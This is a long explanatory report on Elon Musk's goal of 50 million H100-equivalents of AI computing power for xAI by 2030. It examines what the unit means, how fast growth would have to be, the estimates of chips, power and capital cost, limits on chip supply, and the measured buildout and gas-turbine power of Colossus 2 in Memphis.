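# Elon Musk's goal of 50 million H100-equivalents of computing power for xAI by 2030

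## What Musk said in July 2025, and what an H100-equivalent is

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in July 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that reaches users through its own app and through X, Musk's social network. SpaceX bought the company in early 2026 and now runs it under the name SpaceXAI. In July 2025 Musk gave xAI a target for computing power: within five years it should have the equivalent of 50 million H100s online. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip from 2022 to 2024, one of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. At the time xAI was training Grok on about 230,000 GPUs.

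Those GPUs stood in a data center that began as a pitch to investors in May 2024. Gardizy, in *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’*, reported that Musk wanted to join 100,000 H100s into a single machine by the fall of 2025 and would hold himself personally responsible for meeting that date. He beat it by about a year. xAI took over a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and switched the machine on over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 under the name Colossus. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quoted Musk as saying the project took 122 days from start to finish. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on only about 15,000 H100s. Musk promised to double the site, now called Colossus 1, within months, and by February 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that it had the computing power of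 200,000 H100s.

### The post and its setting

On 20 July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that his company would bring well over a million GPUs online by the end of the year. In the post, which Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion* reproduces, he added that his staff had better start "figuring out how to 100x that lol". Musk, who had helped found OpenAI in 2015, had fallen out with Altman and was suing the company.

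Two days later Musk posted that 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at Colossus 1, including 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, according to the text in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. He said a first batch of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start going online within weeks at a second site, Colossus 2. Both sites were for training, and outside cloud companies handled inference, which is running a finished model for its users.

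Musk announced the long-range goal in a separate post the same day, 22 July, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*. xAI was aiming for "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute", with "much better power-efficiency", to be "online within 5 years", which means by July 2030.

The remark about efficiency shows that Musk was using the H100 as a unit of measurement and had no plan to buy 50 million of them. He had already written in June 2024, in a post that TradeTheNews (2024) mentions, that chips were improving so fast that it was not worth sinking a gigawatt of power into H100s. His use of "online" in the July 2025 post is less clear, because he did not specify whether rented chips count or whether xAI has to use the chips itself. The second question began to matter in 2026, when xAI leased much of its capacity to rivals.

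Musk repeated the 50 million figure in August 2025, according to Social Media Today. In a follow-up that Barchart quotes, he wrote that after more thought he found 50 million in five years "about right. Eventually, billions." Tom's Hardware reported that by December he was also claiming xAI would have more AI computing power than everyone else combined within five years. That is a different target, because xAI could reach 50 million H100-equivalents and still miss it if its competitors grew fast enough.

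### One unit, several sizes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent, or H100e, as the peak performance of one H100. A data center's computing power in H100e is the total peak performance of its chips divided by that of one H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e.

But every AI chip has several peak speeds, depending on how many bits it uses for each number. Speed here means floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second, or FLOPS. A number takes 16 bits in the BF16 format, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second.

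Musk named no format. Epoch AI does, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOPS per chip) ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

Epoch chose 8 bits because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware interpreted Musk's post using BF16, a 16-bit format, and called the 16-bit formats the most popular for training. The choice made little difference in July 2025, because a B200, the GPU inside the GB200, is worth about 2.3 H100s in either format by the specifications in Tom's Hardware's table.

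The two readings give different results for Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia's sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in matrices with a suitable pattern of zeros. Most work does not use sparsity, so the relevant speeds are the "dense" ones, which are half as high. Nvidia's sheet for Vera Rubin, the generation that SpaceX plans to install in 2027, gives dense speeds for most formats and a sparse one for FP4 inference. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so FP4 speeds have to be compared with its FP8 speed. The last column below is this report's own calculation from the two sheets.

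| Comparison | One Rubin GPU (petaFLOPS) | One H100 (petaFLOPS) | H100e per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 against BF16, both dense | 4 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| FP8 against FP8, both dense | 17.5 | 1.98 | 8.8 |
| Dense FP4 against dense FP8 | 35 | 1.98 | 17.7 |
| Sparse FP4 against dense FP8 | 50 | 1.98 | 25.3 |

Depending on the comparison, one Rubin chip is worth 4, 9 or 25 H100s, so meeting Musk's goal could take anywhere from about 2 million to about 12 million Rubin chips. The figure of 25 is the hardest to defend because it uses a different number format and sparsity setting for each chip, and both differences favor Rubin.

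One way to remove the effect of the format is to multiply each speed by the number of bits, as US export rules do with a measure called Total Processing Performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, puts the H100 at about 15,800 on that scale. The result is the same in BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). A Rubin GPU scores 64,000 in BF16 and 140,000 in both FP8 and dense FP4 (own calculation), which makes it worth 4 or 9 H100s, not 25. Nvidia similarly projects that Vera Rubin can train a certain type of very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 generation needs. If each of those older GPUs equals a little over two H100s, a Rubin GPU equals about nine. The FP8 figure of nine is the most sensible one for training.

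Early press reports converted the goal into different totals, with Tom's Hardware giving 50 exaFLOPS and TweakTown 200. Both figures appear to be too low by a factor of 1,000, since fifty million chips at about one petaFLOPS each make 50 *zettaFLOPS*. This apparent error does not affect Tom's Hardware's chip counts. The fourfold difference between the two figures would be explained if TweakTown used the H100's sparse FP8 speed and Tom's Hardware used its dense BF16 speed.

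xAI's own reporting has the same hole in it. In a funding announcement of 6 January 2026 xAI (2026) said that it had ended 2025 with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents", and again gave no format. Epoch's estimates for the two Colossus sites at that time add up to about 560,000. Counting the newer chips at their FP4 speed would double their share and bring the total to roughly 920,000 (own calculation), which closes most of the gap. xAI may also have counted chips that were not yet running.

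### What peak speed leaves out

Even once the number format is settled, an H100e measures only arithmetic speed. The H200, which made up part of the second half of Colossus 1, has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves data in and out of that memory 43% faster, which makes it the better chip for many jobs.

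Memory speed matters because a chip can't multiply numbers until it has read them from memory. When a language model writes an answer, the hardware has to read the model's parameters repeatedly, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A Rubin GPU has 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory capacity. It therefore equals more H100s by bandwidth than by its BF16 rating, and fewer by capacity, but well under nine by either measure.

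Networking also slows training. A large run spreads one model over tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step, and much of the arithmetic hardware can sit idle during these exchanges. Tom's Hardware lists memory bandwidth, model size, software and the links between chips among the factors that determine actual training speed. Large runs often reach less than half of the chips' peak speed. Breakdowns and gaps between jobs reduce output further. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

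The goal of 50 million H100e therefore describes the hardware xAI would own or control. The amount of useful work xAI got from that hardware would depend on engineering that the unit does not measure.

### How fast xAI would have to grow

Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 had about 280,000 H100e on 22 July 2025, the day of the post. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes the site as roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200s. Counting each H100 or H200 as one H100e and each GB200 as 2.3 gives a rough total of 270,000, close to Epoch's estimate.

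The numbers in the second group are ambiguous because a "GB200" is, strictly speaking, a module with two GPUs. In Epoch's experience, people in the industry who quote such numbers usually mean single GPUs, and Epoch's total for Colossus 1 fits that reading. Tom's Hardware instead counted Musk's 550,000 for Colossus 2 as two-GPU modules and got more than a million GPUs.

From 280,000 the required growth follows in a few steps (own calculation):

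- 50,000,000 ÷ 280,000 ≈ 180, so computing power has to rise about 180-fold.
- 180 is about 2 to the power of 7.5, so it has to double seven and a half times.
- 60 months ÷ 7.5 = 8 months per doubling, or growth of about 2.8 times a year.

The result depends little on the starting point. If Epoch's estimate were off by 30% in either direction, the doubling time would change by less than half a month. The choice of number format matters more. If Musk met the goal with Rubin chips, counting each as 25 H100e, those chips would come to about 17.5 million H100e by Epoch's 8-bit measure, and doubling every ten months would be enough.

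The industry has managed a doubling every eight months before. Colossus 1 went from 100,000 to 280,000 H100e in under eleven months, which is a doubling about every seven months. Epoch finds that the record for the largest single AI data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. But that record passed between Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, each of which built in bursts. To meet Musk's goal, xAI alone would have to sustain nearly the same rate for five years.

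The last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million H100e, would come in the final eight months. Epoch estimated in November 2025 that chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100e to all customers worldwide over the preceding several years, and it later put sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million. xAI would have to add more than either total in those eight months.

### Computing power and AGI

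Musk did not say in his sentence about 50 million H100s what the computing power was for. Readers tended to assume it was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Musk talked about AGI a good deal in the following months, but mostly in connection with one model, Grok 5.

On 17 September 2025, Musk wrote that xAI now had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* reproduces the post. Webull's *Elon Musk Thinks xAI Can Achieve AGI With Grok 5* says he was replying to a chart of Grok 4's scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. On 18 October, he said the probability was "now at 10% and rising", as TeslaMagz reported. He also said that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which is hard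 to reconcile with a 10% probability.

Musk linked AGI to computing power most clearly at a staff meeting in December. He told employees that xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026, according to Business Insider's account, relayed in *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* (Shibu, 2025). He described the next two to three years as decisive, with the rapid scaling of computing and data determining who would win, and said that xAI could draw on $20 billion to $30 billion in funding a year. In its January funding announcement, xAI claimed a "decisive compute advantage" and said Grok 5 was in training, but it gave its mission as "Understanding the Universe" and did not mention AGI.

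These dates do not fit the idea that AGI requires 50 million H100e. If Grok 5 could reach AGI in 2026, it would do so on a few percent of that amount at most. Musk's 2025 statements make more sense if the goal is to win a race and to have the capacity to run very capable models for a great many people once those models exist. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is more explicit, describing the company's data center program as the foundation for delivering "the benefits of AGI", which concerns spreading the technology as much as inventing it.

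A language model learns by predicting text and adjusting its parameters after each error. Musk's goal builds on a finding that AI companies have relied on since about 2020: the error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computation used to train it grow together, and lower error tends to bring new abilities. Researchers later found that computation could also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and keeps what works, and for longer reasoning before each answer. xAI said it trained the Grok 4 series with reinforcement learning on the scale of its original text training. More hardware helps with all of these and lets researchers try more ideas in parallel.

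The curve flattens, however. Each doubling of computation brings an improvement of the same size, so a 180-fold increase brings something like seven and a half such improvements, and nothing close to a model 180 times as good. The 50 million H100-equivalents also have to cover everything the company does, including experiments, training several models and serving users.

A second objection is that rivals can buy hardware too, so other factors decide the outcome. Social Media Today argued in August 2025 that capacity does not settle who wins, since each company still has to find valuable uses and partners. xAI's own history gives the objection some support. By Epoch's data, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center in the world from September 2024 until June 2025. Musk had said in July 2024 that Grok-3, which was to be trained there, should be the most powerful AI in the world on release.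 Yet in March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Nine of his eleven cofounders had left by then. A later headline in The Information, on his first address to the staff of the coding software company Cursor, reads "Grok Is Falling Behind". This history counts against Musk's claim to his staff that scaling would determine the winners, since xAI scaled faster than almost anyone and still had to start over. It does not refute the case for scale, because Grok might have trailed further with fewer chips.

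## The first estimates of chips, power and cost, July to December 2025

Much of the 2025 coverage of Musk's goal relied on one estimate, which Anton Shilov made for Tom's Hardware shortly after the post. Shilov used the H100's speed and its power draw of 700 watts to work out how many of each later Nvidia chip would match 50 million H100s. The H100s would draw 35 gigawatts (GW), about the output of 35 large nuclear reactors. Reaching the target with Rubin would take 5.2 million chips and 9.4 GW. With Feynman, the generation planned after Rubin, it would take 1.3 million chips and 4.7 GW in 2028, and an improved Feynman Ultra would cut the number of chips to 650,000 in 2029. Shilov called the computing target "more than achievable" in five years and left open whether xAI could find the power.

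Nvidia had published no speeds for Feynman, so Shilov assumed that the BF16 speed of its chips would double with every generation. He called the result speculative, but other outlets repeated his estimates of 650,000 chips and 4.7 GW with less caution.

### Errors in the estimate

The doubling rule relies on the B300, the improved Blackwell chip of 2025. Shilov gave its BF16 speed as 5 petaFLOPS, 2.2 times the B200's. Nvidia's sheet for a rack of 72 B300s lists 360 petaFLOPS, or 5 per chip, but according to a footnote, such figures assume sparsity. The B300's dense speed is 2.5 petaFLOPS, about 11% above the B200's 2.25. Shilov had compared the B300's sparse speed with the B200's dense speed. At the B300's dense speed, 50 million H100e would take about 20 million chips, almost twice the 10.4 million in his table.

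Shilov made the same error for Rubin, assuming 9.6 petaFLOPS in BF16. Nvidia's dense figure is 4 petaFLOPS, so the goal would take about 12.5 million Rubin chips. In FP8, however, a Rubin chip equals nearly nine H100s, and the count falls to 5.7 million, close to Shilov's 5.2 million. His count for Feynman Ultra is also roughly right for FP8, although he used BF16. If speed doubled three more times from Rubin's actual figure, the goal would take 1.5 million chips in BF16 and about 700,000 in FP8 (own calculation).

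A bigger problem is that the power figures cover only the AI chips. Processors, memory, network switches and cooling also draw power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. At that ratio, Shilov's estimates would rise from 9.4 GW to about 19 GW for Rubin and from 35 GW to about 70 GW for H100s.

### Redoing the sum from a working data center

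A data center that is already running gives a better starting point, since its totals include the supporting equipment. Stargate Abilene is a campus in Texas where Oracle operates chips for OpenAI. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded an expansion there of 100,800 B300s, which added 255,000 H100e, 206 megawatts and $7.8 billion in capital cost. Scaling that expansion up to Musk's goal takes four steps (own calculation):

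- 50,000,000 ÷ 255,000 ≈ 196 expansions of the same size.
- 196 × 100,800 ≈ 20 million chips.
- 196 × 206 megawatts ≈ 40 GW.
- 196 × $7.8 billion ≈ $1.5 trillion.

The 40 GW is IT power, which supplies the computing hardware but not the cooling. The result does not depend only on Nvidia's prices and designs. Epoch's October entries for two sites that Anthropic uses imply 36 GW and $1.4 trillion with Google's chips, and 48 GW and $1.8 trillion with Amazon's (own calculation).

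These totals are still too high as a forecast for 2030, because xAI would buy most of the hardware late. If its computing power doubled every eight months, three quarters of the 50 million H100e would arrive after March 2029, when Nvidia should be selling chips much better than the B300. Rubin already offers some of that improvement. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else in the data center. At that rate, the goal would need about 14 GW counted in FP8 or 31 GW counted in BF16 (own calculation). Customers' data centers are likely to be less efficient than a vendor's design, so the real figures would probably be somewhat higher.

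### The trend in the largest machines

Three months before Musk's post, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) published an extrapolation to 2030 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that the speed of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip had both grown about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, and power use doubled every year.

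Starting from Colossus 1 in March 2025, "Trends in AI Supercomputers" projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would have 20 million H100e, measured by 16-bit performance. The machine would contain 2 million chips, draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion, plus roughly $90 billion for the buildings and power equipment. According to the paper, chip production and investment could probably keep up, but power was a greater concern because no industrial site of any kind used 9 GW. The paper predicted that companies would spread large training runs over several locations.

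Musk's goal is two and a half times the size of that machine, but Pilz and colleagues counted only the chips on a single campus, while Musk's goal covers a whole company, which can have many campuses. xAI could therefore reach 50 million H100-equivalents without building the largest machine in the world. It would need about three sites, each slightly smaller than the one in the projection.

Multiplying the projection by 2.5 gives 5 million chips, 22.5 GW and about $725 billion (own calculation). This cost is half the Abilene-based estimate, mainly because the projection assumes five more years of falling prices. It also assumes chips worth ten H100s each at 16 bits, whereas Rubin is worth only four. However, the largest sites have so far grown faster than the paper projected. It projected that the largest site would reach 1 million H100e in June 2027, but Abilene passed that mark in November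 2026.

The table puts the estimates side by side. All but the top row are own calculations.

| Basis for 50 million H100e | Chips | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov's estimate with Rubin, July 2025 | 5.2 million | 9.4 GW, chips alone | not given |
| B300s, at Abilene's ratios | 20 million | 40 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| Rubin, counted in BF16 | 12.5 million | 31 GW | not estimated |
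| Rubin, counted in FP8 | 5.7 million | 14 GW | not estimated |
| Rubin, counted in sparse FP4 | 2 million | 5 GW | not estimated |
| Single-machine trend, times 2.5 | 5 million | 22.5 GW | $725 billion |

Counted in sparse FP4, the goal is a 5 GW project, roughly an eighth of the power that the Abilene figures imply.

### Whether Nvidia could supply the chips

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell units over four quarters (TrendForce, 2025). He expected 20 million units from Blackwell and its successor, compared with 4 million for the H100's generation. Nvidia sometimes counts the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip as two GPUs. If Huang did so here, the number of chips would be half his totals. The bank UBS expected Nvidia to make 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, according to Wccftech.

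At the UBS rate, 20 million B300s would take up Nvidia's entire output for two years and eight months. The 5.7 million Rubin chips of the FP8 count would take nine months of output, spread over five years. But half of xAI's purchases would fall in the last eight months, at a rate of 4.3 million Rubin chips a year, or nearly 60% of Nvidia's 2026 production (own calculation). Nvidia will surely make more and faster chips in 2030 than in 2026, but xAI would still have to outbid Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and others for a very large share of them.

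Nvidia can't increase production at will either, because a few suppliers control the parts. An AI chip consists of logic (the circuits that calculate) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity that year, from at most 40,000 wafers a month to at least 65,000.

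Memory then became the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three producers are effectively sold out and projects that the shortage will last through 2027. The amount of memory needed also depends on the chip. Fifty million H100s would contain 4 billion gigabytes, and 20 million B300s about 5.7 billion. With Rubin in FP8 the total is 1.6 billion (own calculation), but Rubin needs a newer type of memory that is harder to make. Its logic also comes from a more advanced production line, where Nvidia has to compete with phone and PC makers.

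New chip generations can also arrive late. In 2025 the bank JP Morgan forecast that Nvidia would ship 5.7 million Rubin chips in 2026 and only 1.8 million Blackwells, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025). By April 2026 TrendForce (2026) expected Rubin to make up 22% of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year. It blamed the time needed to approve the new memory, along with problems in networking, power and liquid cooling. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July. A similar delay in 2029 would seriously set back Musk's goal, since the largest purchases fall in the final year.

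### How outsiders reacted in 2025

Few early commentators called the goal impossible. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs* judged it "technically plausible but financially and logistically daunting" and put the price of 650,000 future chips in the tens of billions of dollars. Caleb Naysmith of Barchart multiplied 50 million by the H100's price of $25,000 to $40,000 and got $1 trillion to $2 trillion. He added that better chips would lower the cost, but he still expected Musk to spend hundreds of billions.

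The two outlets' cost estimates differ by a factor of more than ten because TechRadar priced Shilov's most optimistic chip count, while Naysmith priced H100s, which xAI did not intend to buy. Naysmith came closer to the $1.5 trillion that Abilene's figures imply for complete data centers. Although his range covers only the chips, it includes that figure because a B300 delivers more computing power per dollar than an H100, and the saving roughly covers the cost of the rest of the site.

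The energy question got the most attention in Asia's electronics trade press. In *xAI's significant expansion in AI computing capabilities sparks concerns over energy supply*, Chang and Hsiao used Shilov's figures of 35 and 4.7 GW to argue that computing power could hardly grow this fast without straining energy resources. They also cited Wccftech's estimate that Colossus 2 might cost up to $2 trillion. That figure is almost certainly for the whole five-year goal, because 50 million H100s at $40,000 each would cost exactly $2 trillion.

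Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was the most prominent admirer of Musk's building program. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Elon Musk the 'ultimate GPU'*, an October 2025 article, quotes him as saying on a podcast that Musk could keep "all of the interdependencies" of a supercomputer in his head. Huang had earlier praised xAI for setting up its first 100,000 GPUs in 19 days, which he said usually takes four years. His praise is good evidence that xAI could build quickly, since Nvidia sees how fast its customers install its chips. It is weaker evidence that xAI could pay for 50 million H100e. Huang also had a financial interest in xAI, since Nvidia was both its main supplier and one of its investors. Business Chief's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on his one Regret in Business* reports that he wished he had invested more.

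The favorable assessments were weakest on money. In December, Jowi Morales wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* that 50 million "could be a plausible target" because Musk seemed willing to burn more than a billion dollars a month. But a billion a month is only $60 billion over five years. Even the $20 billion to $30 billion a year that Musk mentioned to his staff that month would provide at most $150 billion over the same period, about a fifth of the lower estimate in the table and a tenth of the higher one. To reach the goal, xAI would have to raise far more money or get customers to pay for the hardware.

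### "Billions", and more than everyone else combined

Musk later raised the target. In August 2025 he said "Eventually, billions" but gave no date, which makes the claim hard to test. One billion H100e would need about 800 GW at Abilene's ratios, or 280 GW with Rubin chips in FP8 (own calculation). Average US electricity generation is around 500 GW, so several billion would require either far more efficient chips or an enormous expansion of the power supply.

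On 24 December 2025, Musk claimed that xAI would overtake everyone else combined in less than five years. Morales doubted this much more than the goal of 50 million H100-equivalents, arguing that Musk could not outspend Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Oracle and China together.

About 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were probably in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI was using 615,000 H100e in December 2025, about a third of OpenAI's 1.7 million and probably the least of the five leading AI developers.

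The world total was also growing quickly. Epoch AI found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling about every seven months. The pace has since eased, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Both rates lead to a very large number by the middle of 2030, when Musk's goal falls due (own calculation, starting from 20 million at the end of 2025):

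| World growth until mid-2030 | World total | Share of 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 4.3 billion | 1.2% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 1.5 billion | 3.4% |
| Doubling every year | 450 million | 11% |

Growth may well slow. Epoch expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and doubts that it can keep rising at the recent rate without dramatic economic change. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year from 2027 and hardware kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, as it has in the past, the world would still have about 270 million H100e by mid-2030, and xAI's 50 million would be less than a fifth of the total (own calculation). Those 50 million would be a majority only if everyone else held less than 50 million, and the world as a whole is on course to have about 50 million around the end of 2026.

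Musk's two targets are inconsistent. If xAI reached 50 million H100e on time, it would almost certainly have far less computing power than everyone else combined. To exceed that total at the current growth rate, it would need more than 700 million, which is closer to the August figure of "billions" than to the July goal.

The same figures make the July goal look less extravagant than it did when Musk announced it. Starting from 615,000 H100e in December 2025, xAI would have about 45 million by mid-2030 if it matched the world's 2.6-fold annual growth, so 50 million is slightly more than it would need to keep its share of the world's computing power.

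## Building and powering Colossus 2, August 2025 to December 2026

Almost all the computing power that xAI has added since Musk announced his goal is at Colossus 2, on Tulane Road in Memphis. The project began on 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse and about 100 adjacent acres. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW) of hardware, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. They noted that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much, though xAI had a head start because it began with an existing building.

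Chillers alone also don't make a working data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated log of the site, still has its computing power at zero on 8 September, when xAI had not fully connected the gas turbines. The site has grown in large steps since then:

| Date | Main change | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Chillers in place, turbines not fully connected | none | 0 |
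| 19 October 2025 | First 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| 27 November 2026 | Epoch's latest estimate | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e on 1 July, and it later dated that step to mid-June. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. In the late-November figures, it is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, by both electrical and computing power. Epoch AI revises its figures for a site when new evidence comes in, so the extra 300 MW probably took longer to install than the three weeks between the two figures.

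At Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site has cost about $47 billion so far (own calculation).

### How Epoch measures a site it can't enter

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center is a good guide to the power its hardware can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the size of the unit. It then counts the units on satellite images and applies a formula:

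IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. When Epoch knows which chips a site holds, it uses a calculation that it trusts more:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The extra 14% covers computing hardware outside the AI servers. Permits, company statements and drone footage serve as further checks.

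For Colossus 2, Epoch took its chip counts from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before first selling shares to the public. The S-1 lists clusters of about 210 and 220 MW and a planned expansion of over 400 MW. These add up to about 830 MW, and 830 × 1.14 gives the June figure of 946 MW (own calculation). Although it is described as a satellite estimate, it therefore relies partly on the company's own figures. Epoch used the images to check whether SpaceX had carried out the expansion. It found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW, which are 5–10% below the 946 MW figure.

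Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the latest figure, that range is roughly 890 to 1,740 MW. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with another source, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that source's value.

The method can also detect losses of computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows the older site falling from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, when xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers, and recovering in November.

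### Company claims and the measurements

xAI's statement that it ended 2025 with over one million H100-equivalents is the hardest claim to square with these figures. Epoch's estimates for the two sites at that time add up to 554,000. Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, because even 1.4 times that total is only 776,000. Epoch's separate estimate of the chips xAI was using, 615,000 H100e, also falls well short.

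Counting the newer chips at their 4-bit speed would bring the total to only a little over 900,000. Comparing their sparse speeds with the H100's dense speed, or mistaking single GPUs for two-GPU modules, would give the same total (own calculation).

Chips that were not yet running could make up the rest. The second cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB300s, does not appear in Epoch's log until April 2026. Adding all of it at Epoch's 8-bit rate gives 832,000, short of a million. But if xAI counted the newer chips at double speed, about 20,000 GB300s that were not yet running would have brought the total past one million. Some such combination is the most likely explanation. By Epoch's measure, xAI had a little over half of what it claimed.

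In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast that the whole facility would pass 1 GW in February was also too optimistic.

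Total power, including cooling, is typically 20–40% higher than IT power. On that basis, the site passed 1 GW around June and 1.5 GW around November (own calculation). It reached Musk's numbers five to seven months late. A case study of Colossus in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found gaps between company announcements and activity at the site.

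In September 2026 the company planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Subtracting the new chips leaves 780,000, which equals the 230,000 at Colossus 1 plus the 550,000 that Musk promised in July 2025 for Colossus 2. Epoch's June estimate for Colossus 2 was about 440,000, and its November figure implies about 580,000 (own calculation), so the first batch seems to have been complete by late autumn.

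If the 660,000 new GPUs all go to Colossus 2, the site will hold 1.2 million and need about 2.6 GW of IT power. Musk's 6 December post that the site would double in about 30 days implies nearly the same figure. Epoch forecasts 1.776 GW in March 2027, an increase of about 40% in three months. SpaceXAI may well be able to install the chips on Musk's schedule, but finding the electricity to run them is harder.

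### Turbines on trailers

Colossus 2 gets most of its power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Residents and officials in Memphis had objected to the turbines at Colossus 1, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that the second site would have no turbines in the city. xAI then bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven and ran power lines from there to the data center.

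xAI didn't wait for an air permit. On 25 July 2025 it asked the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about running turbines on flatbed trailers. Four days later, the agency's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) classed the turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on its trailer and remain on site for less than twelve months.

Many of the early turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW fleet already served xAI in September 2025, and xAI accounted for two thirds of its 1,700 MW order book. The two companies set up a joint venture to own 900 MW of turbines, in which Solaris holds 50.1% and xAI holds 49.9%. xAI also bought APR Energy, another supplier of mobile turbines.

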